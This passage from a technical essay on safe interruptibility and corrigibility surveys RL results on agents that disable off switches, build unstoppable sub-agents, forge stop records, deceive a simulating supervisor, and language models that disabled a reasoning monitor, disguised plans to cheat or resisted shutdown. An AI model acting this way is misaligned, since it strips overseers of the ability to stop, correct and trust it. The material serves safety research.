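The agent's own policy is $\pi$, and it follows $\pi^{\text{INT}}$ during an interruption. $I(s)$ is the chance that situation $s$ calls for an interruption, and $\theta_t$ limits the chance that the agent then complies. Orseau and Armstrong call $\pi$ safely interruptible if, as $\theta_t$ rises to 1, an agent that has learned under interruptions would still come to act optimally if the interruptions stopped. The definition therefore allows interruptions to mislead the agent for a while, as long as the effect fades.

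Whether an algorithm meets this definition can depend on one term in its update rule. Let $Q(s,a)$ be the estimated value of action $a$ in situation $s$, and let $\alpha$ be the learning rate, which sets how far each update moves the estimate. Q-learning uses

$$Q(s_t,a_t) \leftarrow (1-\alpha)\,Q(s_t,a_t) + \alpha\,\bigl[r_t + \gamma \max_{a'} Q(s_{t+1},a')\bigr],$$

while an algorithm called Sarsa uses

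$$Q(s_t,a_t) \leftarrow (1-\alpha)\,Q(s_t,a_t) + \alpha\,\bigl[r_t + \gamma\, Q(s_{t+1},a_{t+1})\bigr].$$

Q-learning values the next situation by the best action available there, and Sarsa values it by the action the agent actually takes next.

Suppose the household robot is about to enter the hall. Its best action there is worth 6, but half the time its operator makes it stand still, which is worth 3. With no reward for the step into the hall, Q-learning's target is 0.9 × 6 = 5.4 whether or not the operator intervenes. Sarsa's target is 5.4 if the operator leaves the robot alone and 2.7 if not, for an average of 4.05. If a detour were worth 5, a robot using Sarsa would learn to take it and avoid the hall, while a robot using Q-learning would go through the hall. The Q-learning robot would still learn that standing still there is worth little, but this wouldn't lower the value it assigns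 to entering the hall.

Orseau and Armstrong fix Sarsa with a small change. Their version, Safe Sarsa, calculates the target using a next action drawn from the agent's own policy, even when an interruption made the agent do something else. The target is then 5.4 again, apart from the small effect of the agent's random exploratory actions.

An agent that planned perfectly around its interruptions would behave as Sarsa does, so poor learning isn't the cause. Orseau and Armstrong prove this with a two-state example in which γ = 0.5. In the first state, action *b* earns 0.9 and keeps the agent there, while action *a* earns 1 and takes it to the second state. There, *a* earns another 1, but an interruption forces the agent to take *b*, which earns 0. Without interruptions, always choosing *a* is worth 1 + 0.5 + 0.25 + … = 2. If the agent complies with interruptions at least half the time, that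 policy is worth less than 1.75. Always choosing *b* is worth 0.9 × 2 = 1.8, so the agent earns more by staying in the first state, where nobody can interrupt it. However long it learns, its policy is worth 0.2 less than the best uninterrupted policy.

The proof for Q-learning requires the agent to keep trying every action in every situation, which interruptions can prevent. For this reason, $\theta_t$, the chance that the agent obeys once somebody has pressed the button, starts below 1. One permitted schedule is $1 - 1/\sqrt{n}$, where $n$ is the number of visits to a situation. After 100 visits, the agent would still ignore one press in ten. Another schedule depends on the total number of steps, and after a million steps the agent could still ignore about 7 per cent of presses.

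No operator should accept a household robot that does this, but the schedules guard against an operator who interrupts at every opportunity. El Mhamdi, Guerraoui and colleagues use similar schedules in *Dynamic Safe Interruptibility for Decentralized Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2017), and note that practical systems could use faster ones for this reason. If the operator leaves the robot alone on at least some visits to every room, the switch can work every time and the robot can still explore.

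### A robot that can die

Orseau and Armstrong's proof for Q-learning also assumes that the agent can get from any state to any other in finite time. Permanent shutdown and death violate this assumption, since no action leads back from either. The requirement to keep trying every action is just as unsuitable for a robot that can die, because those actions include stepping off the stairs.

A robot stops learning once someone switches it off for good, so permanent shutdown can distort learning only if the robot's record is still used afterwards. This happens in a simulator that restarts after each episode, or in a fleet of robots that share one set of estimates. In both cases the program can record the shutdown as a cut-off. The simulator is also the best place to learn about falls, since the robot can break there as often as necessary.

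Orseau and Armstrong also show how to make an idealised agent safely interruptible in every deterministic world that a computer could simulate, without assuming that the agent can always return to earlier situations. But this result uses a weaker standard of success, which compares the agent with the best policy from whatever situation it has reached. A robot lying broken at the foot of the stairs meets this standard, since no policy could do better from there. The result therefore gives little assurance that a robot will last.

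Pauses cause a different problem because they change the robot's state as well as its action. The battery drains, and the operator may carry the robot to another room. Q-learning can handle this if the program records the pause as an action with those consequences. If the program instead records that the robot chose to vacuum the hall and then ended up in a cupboard with less charge, the robot will learn to treat the move as a result of vacuuming.

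An experiment in *Enter the Matrix* (Riedl and Harrison, 2017) shows what can go wrong. A simulated robot using Q-learning earned 10 points for each step in one cell of a grid and lost 1 point for each step anywhere else. A simulated human walked around and occasionally touched a red button, which moved the robot away from the rewarded cell by remote control. The robot could disable the button by going to it.

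| Condition | Total reward per trial | Robot disables the button |
|---|---|---|
| No interruptions | 9,967 | No |
| Interruptions only after training | 5,655 | No |
| Interruptions during training | 9,945 | Yes |
| Interruptions during training, with the simulated continuation | 9,967 | No |

So these interruptions affected Q-learning, probably because the robot treated them as things that happened to it rather than as its own actions.

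The last row shows Riedl and Harrison's remedy. When the human touches the button, the robot's sensors and motor commands switch to a simulation in which it keeps working and earning reward while the human moves its real body. When the human lets go, a copy of the robot that can't learn drives the body back to work. The learning robot returns to the real world only after that. Without the copy, the robot learned to disable the button in a version of the grid with the button in a different place and no penalty outside the rewarded cell. Riedl and Harrison have no proof that the method works in general, and it needs a simulation that the robot can't distinguish from the real world.

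For a homeostatic robot, the simulation would have to hide a real loss of charge. The non-learning copy could recharge the battery before handing over control.

A cut-off has the same effect without a simulation. The program ends one stretch of experience at the stop and begins another at the restart. As Pardo and colleagues point out for time limits, the agent never experiences a move from the last state of one stretch to the first state of the next. The robot learns that a battery at 60 per cent is worse than one at 80, but it doesn't connect the difference with anything it did before the pause. It therefore wouldn't learn to avoid pauses even without the allowance. If the designer keeps the allowance anyway, the robot has to be able to observe it. Otherwise, a battery at 60 per cent will sometimes incur a penalty and sometimes not, for no reason the robot can detect.

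The cut has to apply to every part of the robot that learns. A robot that also builds a model of its surroundings, or has a memory that lasts through the pause, could still learn that its operator's footsteps come before a low battery. Cutting the record for those parts too would keep the robot from learning to run away, but also from learning to charge before an announced pause. Orseau and Armstrong leave this problem open. They want an agent that is interrupted at 2 a.m. every night to prepare for the interruption without resisting it, and they suspect that this needs a completely different solution.

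### Experiments with off switches and whisky

*AI Safety Gridworlds* turned safe interruptibility into a standard test in 2017. An agent crosses a small warehouse to reach a goal worth 50, losing 1 for every step. On the way it passes a tile that has a 50 per cent chance of freezing it until the episode ends at step 100, and it keeps losing 1 per step while frozen. The agent can disable the freezing by taking a detour over a button. *Discovering Agentic Safety Specifications from 1-Bit Danger Signals* (2026), which reuses the task, lists the direct route as 8 steps, which earns 42 if the agent isn't frozen, and the route over the button as 12 steps, which earns 38.

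An agent that maximizes reward should press the button, which earns 38, because the direct route averages only 0.5 × 42 − 0.5 × 100 = −29. If the losses were cancelled while the agent is frozen, a frozen episode would earn at most 0 and the direct route would average at most 21. So in this task, an exemption that only cancels penalties would still leave the agent better off pressing the button.

The experimenters trained two agents. A2C, which adjusts its policy directly towards whatever has earned more reward, learned to press the button. Rainbow, an elaborate form of Q-learning, did not, but its indifference depended on two changes to the program. The experimenters made it learn from the action the agent actually took when frozen, rather than the one it had proposed. They also turned off a common feature that learns from several steps at once, so that the agent's actual behaviour would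 not influence its estimates. A designer who chose Q-learning for its safe interruptibility could easily lose that property by turning the feature back on.

This test measures safe behaviour by the reward on episodes without an interruption. *AI Safety Gridworlds* warns that training an agent on this measure could introduce a bias, as deleting interrupted episodes does.

Another of the gridworlds shows a drawback of learning algorithms that ignore interruptions. The agent can drink a flask of whisky for a reward of 5 on its way to gold worth 50, but afterwards it moves at random nine times out of ten. Rainbow drank the whisky because Q-learning estimates the value of the next situation as though the agent could still carry out its best action. A version with Sarsa's update learned to avoid the whisky. This is a serious problem for a homeostatic robot because a worn motor also changes what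 the robot does when it tries to act. An algorithm that ignores the operator's overrides might also fail to account for damage to the robot's body.

Langlois and Everitt (2021), in *How RL Agents Behave When Their Actions Are Modified*, studied both cases with a single model, in which the action an agent carries out may differ from the one it chose. They compared Q-learning, ordinary Sarsa, Virtual Sarsa (which makes the same change as Safe Sarsa), and an evolution strategy, which tries out whole policies and keeps those that earn the most reward. They also built a test in which a supervisor simulates the agent's policy and aborts the real task if the simulated agent exploits a flaw in the reward.

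| Algorithm | Disables off switch | Drinks whisky | Under a supervisor who checks by simulation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Q-learning | No | Yes | Tries to exploit the flaw in the real task; supervisor aborts |
| Virtual Sarsa | No | Yes | Same as Q-learning |
| Ordinary Sarsa | Yes | No | Avoids the real task, where the supervisor intervenes |
| Evolution strategy | Yes | No | Does the task honestly in simulation, exploits the flaw in reality |

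Researchers had attributed the earlier results to whether an algorithm learns about the policy it is following, as Sarsa does, or about the best policy, as Q-learning does. Virtual Sarsa does not fit this explanation, because it learns about the policy it is following but still ignores interruptions. The deciding factor is whether the calculation uses the agent's intended next action or the one the interruption imposed. Virtual Sarsa's tendency to disable the switch did rise at the end of training, which Langlois and Everitt put down to unstable learning.

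The evolution strategy earned the most reward and is the most worrying of the four. Ordinary Sarsa can learn to avoid situations where someone overrides it, but the evolution strategy can also shape its policy to mislead the person checking it. Langlois and Everitt argue that Q-learning and Virtual Sarsa are preferable even though they earned less, because their attempts to exploit the flaw were obvious to the supervisor.

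No algorithm in the table passed both the switch test and the whisky test, but Langlois and Everitt point out that one could if the designer chose how to record each kind of change. Q-learning ignores changes to its actions but accounts for changes to its situation. The household robot's program should therefore record a worn motor as part of the robot's situation, and an authorised stop as an imposed action or a cut-off. The program can use the record that sets $x_t$ to choose between these treatments, so a mistake in that record would affect both what the robot learns and what penalties it receives.

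This model is still in use. *Interruption-Aware Recurrent Reinforcement Learning for UAS Navigation Under Temporary Overrides* (2026), a paper about drones, calls the model the closest formal description of the interruptions considered in the paper.

In *Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents*, Çağatan and Zhao (2026) gave four language models a text version of the off-switch task without explaining the goal or the rewards. Qwen3-235B-Thinking scored 41 on the hidden safety measure, about the maximum, while GPT-5-mini scored −18. But Qwen's reasoning showed that it had mistaken the interruption tile for an object to collect. When it walked onto the tile and froze, it concluded that it had picked the object up. A high score on this task is therefore weak evidence that a model is indifferent to interruption. Çağatan and Zhao also trained smaller models by reinforcement learning, but on other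 gridworlds.

### Robots that learn from each other's stops

An exemption for one agent may not be enough when another agent is learning alongside it. El Mhamdi and colleagues describe two self-driving cars on a narrow road. Adam, in the front car, often takes over and brakes, which slows both cars down. He doesn't brake when Bob's car is close behind, for fear of a collision. Bob's car therefore learns to prevent his interruptions by following too closely. Adam can then no longer brake safely, even on snow, although his own car obeys him perfectly.

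El Mhamdi and colleagues replace Orseau and Armstrong's definition with one that doesn't require agents to reach an optimal policy, since groups of learners often don't. Under the new definition, every agent must still explore, and what it learns from a step must not depend on how likely interruptions are. Q-learning agents meet this condition if they can observe one another's actions, because each can tell that a poor result came from its partner standing still. Agents that see only their own actions don't meet it, because they can't identify the cause. For example, if a second household robot holds doors open for the first, the first will do worse whenever the operator pauses its partner, without knowing why.

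The remedy is to signal every interruption to all the agents and delete those steps from their records. Deletion doesn't introduce a bias in this model because the chance of an interruption depends on the situation and the actions, not on the step's outcome. El Mhamdi and colleagues show that the bias returns if interruptions depend on where the step leads. So the household robots should share their operator's pause signals, but if the operator tends to pause them after something goes wrong, a cut-off is safer than deletion.

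### Stops as feedback

People often stop a robot because it is doing something badly, and many robotics researchers use those stops for training. *The Geometry of Learning to Avoid Interventions* (Pronovost, Khetarpal and Srinivasa, 2026) describes a common approach that teaches a policy to avoid interventions. The paper's own algorithm penalizes human stops instead of exempting them, giving a reward of −1 for each step on which the supervisor presses an emergency stop and 0 for every other step.

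Training an agent to avoid interventions can also teach it to avoid the task. In one of Pronovost and colleagues' examples, a supervisor stops a simulated lander whenever it descends too fast near the ground. An agent trained with an earlier method, which only avoids interventions, learned to stay away from the ground altogether. Pronovost and colleagues' agent did land, because their method also keeps the new policy close to one that is already somewhat competent at the task. They judge success by task performance, so their results don't show whether the agent would also hide from its supervisor if it could.

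An exemption discards what the agent could have learned from the stop. If the operator stops a robot just before its hose knocks over a vase, a record cut off at that point shows things going well. The operator could separately penalize the robot for swinging the hose near the vase. But if corrections come only after stops, the robot can still reduce its penalties by avoiding stops. The operator should therefore review a sample of all the robot's working hours, including those in which nobody stopped it.

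## Keeping the exemption when the agent modifies itself or builds others

Learning changes a robot's estimates gradually, but a robot that can rewrite its own software or build other machines could lose the exemption in a single step. The designer therefore needs to know whether the robot has any reason to keep it.

Whether a robot keeps the exemption when it modifies itself or builds others depends partly on where the exemption sits in its software. Arbital's *Convergent strategies of self-modification* describes an agent whose only goal is to make paperclips but whose code contains a shutdown procedure. The agent has a reason to keep the procedure from running, because shutting down would mean fewer paperclips. An exemption added as code outside the robot's goal would be just as vulnerable. If the exemption is part of the reward function, the robot has an incentive to protect it along with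 the rest of its goal.

The usual argument for this incentive is that an agent judges a possible successor by its present goal, and a successor with a different goal would usually serve the present one less well. *Ethical Artificial Intelligence* (2014) presents a proof that an idealised agent, which chooses both an action and its next program at every step, never switches programs if it switches only for a strict gain. Everitt and colleagues (2016), in *Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents*, conclude that the ability to self-modify is harmless only if the agent anticipates the consequences and judges the future by its current utility function. *AGI Safety Literature Review* (2018) adds the condition that the reward function must not favour self-modification.

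*Performance of Bounded-Rational Agents With the Ability to Self-Modify* (2020) makes a related assumption, that an agent's utility stays the same if one deletes all mention of self-modification from its history. A survival drive can break this assumption by penalising a robot for any change to its own code, in which case results that rely on the assumption don't apply.

### Armstrong's filter

Armstrong made a similar argument for indifference in 2010. He treated the adjustment that makes an agent indifferent to an event as a filter $F$, which turns the original utility function $u$ into $v = F(u)$. Filtering $v$ again changes nothing, because the average utility is already the same whether or not the event happens:

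$$F(v) = v.$$

Any utility function that the filter leaves unchanged is indifferent to the event. Armstrong expected an agent with such a function to choose successors whose functions the filter also leaves unchanged, unless it had a special reason to avoid them. He also suggested coding the filter in one central place, where people could easily check it. An outside reviewer could then apply the filter to a proposed successor's utility function and reject the successor if the function changed.

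Armstrong called the conclusion evident but acknowledged that it isn't automatically true. For example, another agent might threaten to blow up every AI with a filtered utility function. Miller, Yampolskiy and Häggström (2020), in *An AGI Modifying Its Utility Function*, argue more generally that an AI may gain from changing its utility function in order to bargain, make promises or resist blackmail. A household robot might drop its exemption if a neighbour's robot would share a charger only with machines that nobody could switch off during charging.

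Armstrong also worried that the agent might raise the value of defecting in worlds where the event never happens. The filter doesn't cover those worlds, so a successor could pass the reviewer's check while placing a high value on, say, disconnecting the stop mechanism before anyone uses it.

### A controller that ignores stop commands

Even a successor with the right utility function may have equipment that doesn't stop on command. Soares and colleagues imagine an agent writing software for the heavy machinery on a building site. Making the machinery halt on command takes a little extra time, and a utility-indifferent agent won't spend it. They prove in Theorem 6 that such an agent chooses an action that is better for its normal goal over one that is better for its shutdown goal, no matter how small the gain or how large the loss.

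Suppose the charged robot can install a motor controller that lowers its drive penalties by 0.1 but ignores stop commands. The robot's shutdown utility is 0 if it stops safely and −50 if it keeps moving.

| Motor controller | Value if nobody presses | Shutdown utility after a press | Compensation | Total after a press |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Present one | 6 | 0 | 6 | 6 |
| New one | 6.1 | −50 | 56.1 | 6.1 |

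The compensation is the running value minus the expected shutdown utility. Installing the new controller lowers the shutdown utility by 50 and raises the running value by 0.1, so the compensation rises by 50.1. The robot therefore gains 0.1 whether or not anyone presses the button, and it would make the same choice if the −50 were −5 million.

Without compensation, the exemption would give the robot a stronger incentive to adopt the new controller. If the chance of a shutdown is 0.3, the present controller gives the robot an expected 0.7 × 6 = 4.2, and the new one gives it 6.1 because the robot would keep working after the command. Compensation reduces this gain from 1.9 to 0.1 but can't eliminate it. Causal indifference can turn the gain into a loss because it counts the 50 lost under a shutdown request against the 0.1 gained without one.

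Soares and colleagues trace the problem to a conflict between two of their requirements. An agent that pursues its normal goal exactly as if nobody will press the button can't also devote resources to obeying a press. But requiring it to preserve its shutdown behaviour no matter how many resources that takes would also be a mistake, because it might use up valuable resources repeatedly checking that it could still stop. They add that Armstrong's version of indifference avoids this failure but still leads to bad gambles.

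A reviewer therefore has to test machines as well as utility functions. Before the household robot can use a new controller, someone should send the controller a stop command and check whether the motors halt. The external power switch should also cut power to every part the robot adds.

### Copies, repairs and changed set-points

The program can apply the penalty of 100 for ceasing to function only if it can tell whether the robot still exists. *Mortal Machines* (2025) asks what death means for a process that people can copy, pause, reset or erase. A survival penalty needs a definition of death that a program can apply.

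*Delusion, Survival, and Intelligent Agents*, by Ring and Orseau, gives one definition of survival. Its idealised "survival agent" gets a utility of 1 at each step if its code is identical to its original code, and 0 otherwise. This definition is easy to check, but it counts a bug fix as the same loss as erasure. A pause can also count as a loss. In one of the paper's environments, a certain action deletes the agent's code for one step and restores it on the next. Once the agent considers this environment likely enough, it never tries the action again, even if the action has since become harmless.

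A household robot with this definition would need a permanent exemption after every authorised update, because its code would never again match the original. It would have a reason to restore a corrupted file, but not to fix a bug in its original code unless a human ordered the fix.

Another option is to count the robot as surviving while any copy of its software is running. Suppose it has a 5 per cent chance of breaking for good on the stairs, which is an expected penalty of 5. If keeping a copy on the household computer lowers its reward by 1, making the copy is a net gain of 4. The exemption doesn't prevent this, because it covers only human stops and the robot makes the copy to avoid the penalty for a fall. But when the operator later switches the robot off, the copy keeps running. The survival penalty also no longer gives the robot a reason to stay off the stairs.

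It is safer to attach the penalty to one physical body, listed in a register that the external controller keeps. A copy on another machine then does not reduce the penalty. The robot still counts as the same body when the operator replaces a motor or battery, and an operator who replaces everything can transfer the registration as an authorised modification. The robot may still have a reason to make copies for its tasks, since two robots can clean faster than one. A stop should therefore count as complete only when every process the robot started has stopped.

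Set-points raise the same question of which standard applies after a change. A robot that judges plans by its present set-point of 80 gains nothing by lowering that set-point to match a half-empty battery. Perrier (2026) argues formally in *Deconstructing Superintelligence* that the usual account of self-modification collapses once an agent can also modify the standard by which it measures change. This is a reason to store the robot's set-points and registration where only the operator can alter them.

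### Triggering the exemption falsely

A robot that learns from recorded reward may not judge changes by its present goal. If it locked its battery sensor's reading at 80 per cent, its recorded drive penalties would disappear, and its apparent running value would rise to 10, from 6 if charged or −5 if depleted, at least until the battery went flat. If it also changed the record so that every failure appeared to be an authorised stop, $x_t$ would always be 1 and even a fall downstairs would carry no penalty. A robot whose goal depended on its real condition would gain nothing from either change.

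Ring and Orseau call any means by which an agent can alter its own inputs a delusion box. Their reinforcement-learning agent receives rewards between 0 and 1 and could use the box to give itself 1 at every step. If it expects an average reward of $\bar r$ without the box, it starts using the box at the latest when it considers the probability that the box exists to be above

$$\frac{1}{2-\bar r}.$$

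With an average reward of 0.5, the threshold is two in three.

Forging can also lead an agent to protect its own code, which is worse for an operator. Ring and Orseau consider a simplified case where the agent either keeps its code or becomes a program that always does the same useless thing. They show that the optimal agent behaves exactly like the survival agent, because it can have the maximum reward for as long as its code stays intact, and only a change to the code threatens that. A household robot that had learned to forge exemptions could end up the same way. It would no longer care about its battery in itself, but it would have a strong reason to resist a repair that would end the forgery.

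*Self-modification and mortality in artificial agents* (Orseau and Ring, 2011) describes an agent that can change its own code, which the environment can only read. Mortality already arises in this setting because the agent can change itself into something that no longer pursues its goal. *Memory Issues of Intelligent Agents* (Orseau and Ring, 2012) adds that an agent's memory is part of its environment, so the environment can alter that memory. The record of who caused a stop is a memory of this kind. Keeping it in the external controller helps only if the robot can't reach the controller. A second battery sensor that reports directly to the operator would reveal whether the robot had tampered with the first.

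### Holtman's design

Holtman tried to give an agent a positive reason to preserve its stop function. In this model the reward function is part of the world, so the agent or anything else could change it. Write the state of the world as $rx$, where $r$ is the agent's reward function and $x$ is everything else. The agent picks the action $a$ that maximises

$$\sum_{sy} p(rx, a, sy)\,\bigl[r(rx, sy) + \gamma V(r, sy)\bigr],$$

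where $p$ is the probability that the action leads to the next state $sy$, in which the agent's reward function is $s$. The value $V(r, sy)$ predicts what an agent with reward function $s$ will do but scores it by the present function $r$.

Holtman argues that Soares and colleagues' negative result is partly due to their model, in which the agent can't lose its reward function and so has no reason to protect it. The simulated car factory gives this some support. At one step, the agent could rewrite its reward function without losing any production. It refused every change that would have led its successor to build different cars, both before and after the button press, and was indifferent to changes that didn't affect behaviour.

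This does not contradict Theorem 6. Holtman's compensation subtracts what an agent with an intact shutdown goal would achieve after a press. If the robot rewrote its shutdown goal so that it kept moving, its total after a press would be −50 + 6 − 0 = −44, so it would leave the goal alone. With the faulty controller, even an agent with an intact shutdown goal would achieve only −50. The total is then −50 + 6.1 + 50 = 6.1, so the robot installs the controller.

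To keep equipment ready for shutdown, Holtman adds a readiness penalty. The agent loses 10,000 at each step before the shutdown button is pressed if an agent with the shutdown goal could not achieve a minimum amount from that point. Two tests show the effect. In one, the agent could give up one car to prevent the loss of electric-car production, which it would need after the button was pressed. In the other, it could build a second petrol-car line run by a sub-agent, and a stoppable sub-agent took the same resources to build as an unstoppable one.

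| Agent | Protects electric-car production | Sub-agent it builds | Lobbies over the button |
|---|---|---|---|
| No compensation | Yes | Stoppable | Yes |
| Full compensation | No | Either | No |
| Full compensation and readiness penalty | Yes | Stoppable | No |
| 90 per cent compensation | Not tested | Stoppable | Yes |

The fully compensated agent was indifferent between the two sub-agents only because they cost the same. By Theorem 6, it would have chosen the unstoppable one if it had been even slightly cheaper. The readiness penalty prevents this by changing the agent's normal goal. For the household robot, a penalty of 10,000 for being unable to stop would far outweigh the 0.1 it could save with the faulty controller.

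The penalty covers only what the shutdown goal measures. Holtman's shutdown goal counted finished cars, so the agent had no reason to ensure that a sub-agent building only engines could be stopped. A shutdown goal that measured only the household robot's own motors would not cover a lawnmower the robot had started. Holtman expects that advanced agents will still prefer sub-agents they can stop, because their plans may change. That is plausible, but the proof doesn't establish it, and the robot's operator might not be able to stop a sub-agent that the robot can.

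The proof also rests on three assumptions:

1. The agent always has a best action that leaves its reward function intact.
2. The reward for an outcome doesn't depend on which reward function the agent has stored.
3. Nothing else in the world reacts to which function it has stored.

The first assumption fails if the agent can be bribed. When something offered the simulated agent free petrol cars for deleting its compensation term, it refused four and accepted six, then lobbied to delay the button press. With a penalty of 10,000 for any change to the reward function, bribing it took about 5,000 cars. Holtman warns that too large a penalty would lead an agent to build elaborate defences against unlikely hazards such as meteorites, and to give in to threats that aren't very credible. The penalty would also amount to a new survival drive, one that protects the agent's code instead of its battery.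 An operator's edit to the reward function would trigger the penalty, so the exemption would have to cover such edits.

If the third assumption fails, the agent can gain from what Holtman calls virtual self-sabotage. It builds a device that disrupts electric-car production when it detects the shutdown reward function. This lowers the amount the compensation formula subtracts, so the compensation rises. The simulated agent built the device and then lobbied for an earlier button press. Holtman suggests shielding the agent's computer so that no device can read the reward function, or using a revised formula that doesn't need the second and third assumptions.

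Inspection is still necessary. Holtman compares the stop function to one safety layer in a nuclear plant or aircraft, where regulators often also require strong external auditing. For a self-modifying robot, the auditor should look for devices that respond to the robot's internal state, and for machines the robot has started that aren't counted in its shutdown goal.

### What an outside check can establish

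*Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (Nayebi, 2025) proves that no program can always decide whether an agent that an attacker has altered arbitrarily will ever violate corrigibility. The proof uses the halting problem, which no program can solve because it requires deciding, for every program, whether it will eventually finish.

For any program $P$, one can build a robot that runs $P$, obeys every stop command until $P$ finishes, and ignores the next one. A checker that could always tell whether a robot will ever disobey could also tell whether $P$ will ever finish, which no checker can do for every program. Nayebi extends the result to checkers that use existing oversight methods, such as having AI systems debate each other.

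The theorem rules out a single test that works for every robot, but people can still verify some robots. For example, a robot whose motors run through a simple relay that cuts the power on command is easy to check, whatever its software does. The alternatives Nayebi lists are to allow only kinds of agent that a checker can handle, accept statistical guarantees, or rely on several layers of incentives, detection and response. In Nayebi's own design, every sub-agent inherits its parent's objectives unchanged.

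Nayebi also argues that checking becomes practical over a fixed number of steps. But a 900-hour test can't detect a robot that starts to disobey in its thousandth hour. Repeated trials can also miss rare failures. A robot that ignores one stop command in 2,000 has a 22 per cent chance of passing all 3,000 independent trials.

Restricting what the robot may change is therefore more dependable than testing whatever it becomes, though it can also block improvements. Fallenstein and Soares (2014), in *Problems of self reference in self improving space time embedded intelligence*, study agents that approve a change to themselves only if they can prove it is safe. They warn that such rules can be so loose that they allow obviously bad changes, or so strict that they block obviously good ones. For a household robot, strictness does little harm. The robot can propose a new controller for its operator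 to install after a stop test. If the operator wrongly refuses a good one, the robot loses 0.1.

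## Comparing the exemption with other designs

Even when the stopped value matches the running value, a robot with the exemption still plans as though nobody will stop it, and the compensation it receives depends on estimates that are hard to check. Four other designs try to make an agent stoppable without compensating it for each stop. All four can be applied to the same household robot, which has running values of 6 and −5 and a survival penalty of 100.

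### Rewarding actions as though the robot refused every stop

In *Corrigibility Transformation*, Rubi Hudson begins by giving the agent the ability to refuse updates, including shutdowns, at no cost. An agent that can simply refuse has no reason to spend anything on preventing updates, so the designer only has to remove the reason to refuse. Each action $a$ comes in two versions: $a_0$ refuses any update that arrives while the agent is acting, and $a_1$ accepts it. The new reward is

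$$R_C(s, a_i) = Q_G(s, a_0) + \delta\,\mathbf{1}[i = 1].$$

$Q_G(s,a_0)$ is the total future reward the agent would expect under its original goal $G$ if it took the action and kept refusing updates. The second term is a small bonus, $\delta$, for choosing the version of the action that accepts updates. The new discount factor is 0, so the agent picks the action with the highest immediate reward, and only $Q_G$ accounts for future rewards.

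With $\delta = 0.5$ and the survival penalty of 100 still in force, the charged robot's options are:

| Action | Reward if it refuses stops | Reward if it accepts them |
|---|---|---|
| Works | 6 | 6.5 |
| Hides in the cupboard | −4 | −3.5 |

The robot earns the most by working and accepting stops. It gets the bonus whether or not anyone sends a stop, so it gains nothing by provoking one. The depleted robot gets −4.5 for carrying on, and −5.5 if it also gets in its operator's way, which subtracts 1. Blocking the hallway when the charger is broken doesn't help either, because the calculation assumes that the robot would refuse the resulting pause.

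Hudson calls a goal corrigible if guaranteeing that it would survive every update sent through a designated channel never changes which actions are best. Under the main theorem, the transformation turns any "basic" goal into a corrigible one, with no loss of performance before the first update request. A basic goal is one whose reward doesn't depend on which goal the agent has stored, a condition that Holtman's proof also requires. The performance result assumes that an action has the same outcome whatever goal the agent has internally.

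Some survival drives meet this condition and others don't.

| Survival drive | Basic? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Distance from a fixed set-point of 80 | Yes | It depends only on the battery |
| Distance from whatever set-point is in memory | No | At 60 per cent charge, changing the stored figure from 80 to 60 cuts the drive from 20 to 0 |
| Penalty if the body breaks or loses power | Yes | The body is not part of the goal |
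| Penalty if the program changes | No | The program includes the goal |

The theorem does not cover Ring and Orseau's survival agent, which values keeping its original code, or an agent with Holtman's penalty for any change to its reward function. The transformation removes reasons to protect a goal as a means to something else, but each of these agents also has a reason to protect its goal for its own sake.

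The transformation makes the exemption unnecessary for a penalty tied to the robot's body. $Q_G$ is calculated as if the robot refuses stops, so it leaves out the penalty of 100 for a human shutdown but still includes the penalty of 100 for a fall, which the robot can't refuse. This separates the two causes without computing $x_t$, although the designer still has to decide which channels count as designated.

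The same assumption makes the robot careless about stops. Like a utility-indifferent robot, it takes the ramp while carrying its tray of glasses. It also switches off its radio receiver to reduce its drive penalties by 0.1. Hudson acknowledges that an agent may prevent shutdown as an unintended side effect and, like Holtman, advises ensuring that disrupting the stop mechanism always carries a penalty for the agent.

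There is also a conflict with the external controller. If the controller cuts the power whatever the robot chooses, the robot can't refuse, and an accurate prediction for $a_0$ would include the shutdown and its penalty. The robot would then have a reason to hide again. The designer could avoid this by training the predictions in a simulator where refusals work, then using them on a real robot that can't refuse.

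### What the experiments with the transformation found

In Hudson's gridworld with one designated and one undesignated shutdown tile, each tile sent a signal 90 per cent of the time unless the agent had disabled it. The table gives the results of 64 training runs per method, with both tiles active at the start.

| Training method | Accepted shutdown | Disabled the designated tile |
|---|---|---|
| Corrigibility transformation | 89% | 3% |
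| Ordinary reward | 6% | 11% |
| Extra reward of 2 for shutting down | 6% | 11% |
| Extra reward of 128 for shutting down | 9% | 11% |
| No ability to refuse | 0% | 63% |

Forcing an agent to obey without changing its incentives can backfire: in the last row, most agents took extra steps to disable the signal. The fourth row is odd because reaching the goal earned only 32, so an agent offered 128 for shutting down should have accepted. All the agents had first practised on 512 episodes in which they always refused. This habit probably made the alternatives look worse than their incentives alone would have, although the transformation overcame the same habit.

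In a second experiment, agents earned a reward of 1 for every fruit they picked. Picking a supervised unripe fruit usually triggered an update to a policy that picks only ripe fruit. Agents with the transformation accepted the update in 95 to 98 per cent of runs, depending on how much fruit there was, compared with about 5 per cent for ordinary agents. Agents that couldn't refuse the update mostly avoided the supervised fruit. A large reward for being updated worked almost as well as the transformation where fruit was plentiful, but those agents often ignored a ripe fruit next to them to look for a supervised unripe one that would get them updated.

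Hudson also tried the idea on three language models, using only a prompt. The models had to pass coding tests that nobody can pass honestly, while a second model monitored their reasoning and would shut them down before their code ran if it detected a plan to cheat. When the prompt told the models how to disable the monitor, they did so 73.4 per cent of the time on average. When it also described the transformed goal, the figure fell to 1.0 per cent. Attempts to disguise their reasoning fell from 17.3 to 0.1 per cent. The models cheated about as often as before.

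This is weak evidence for the transformation itself, because the second prompt told the models to act as though they would disable the monitor "but without actually disabling the monitor". Plain instructions can have a similar effect. *Revisiting the shutdown problem* describes tests by Schlatter and colleagues in which telling models to allow shutdown cut resistance to 0 per cent in GPT-5 and 2 per cent in o3, though only to 72 per cent in Grok 4. The drop in disguised reasoning is harder to attribute to obedience, but only the earlier prompt had asked the models not to get caught. A prompt that only banned disabling the monitor would have been a useful comparison.

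### Extending the transformation to successor agents

On its own, the transformation doesn't stop the robot from installing the motor controller that saves 0.1 but ignores stop commands. Hudson's extension first subtracts a penalty from any action that creates an agent without the same property:

$$R_P(s,a) = Q_G(s,a) - \delta_P\,\mathbf{1}[a \in \mathcal{A}_{NRC}].$$

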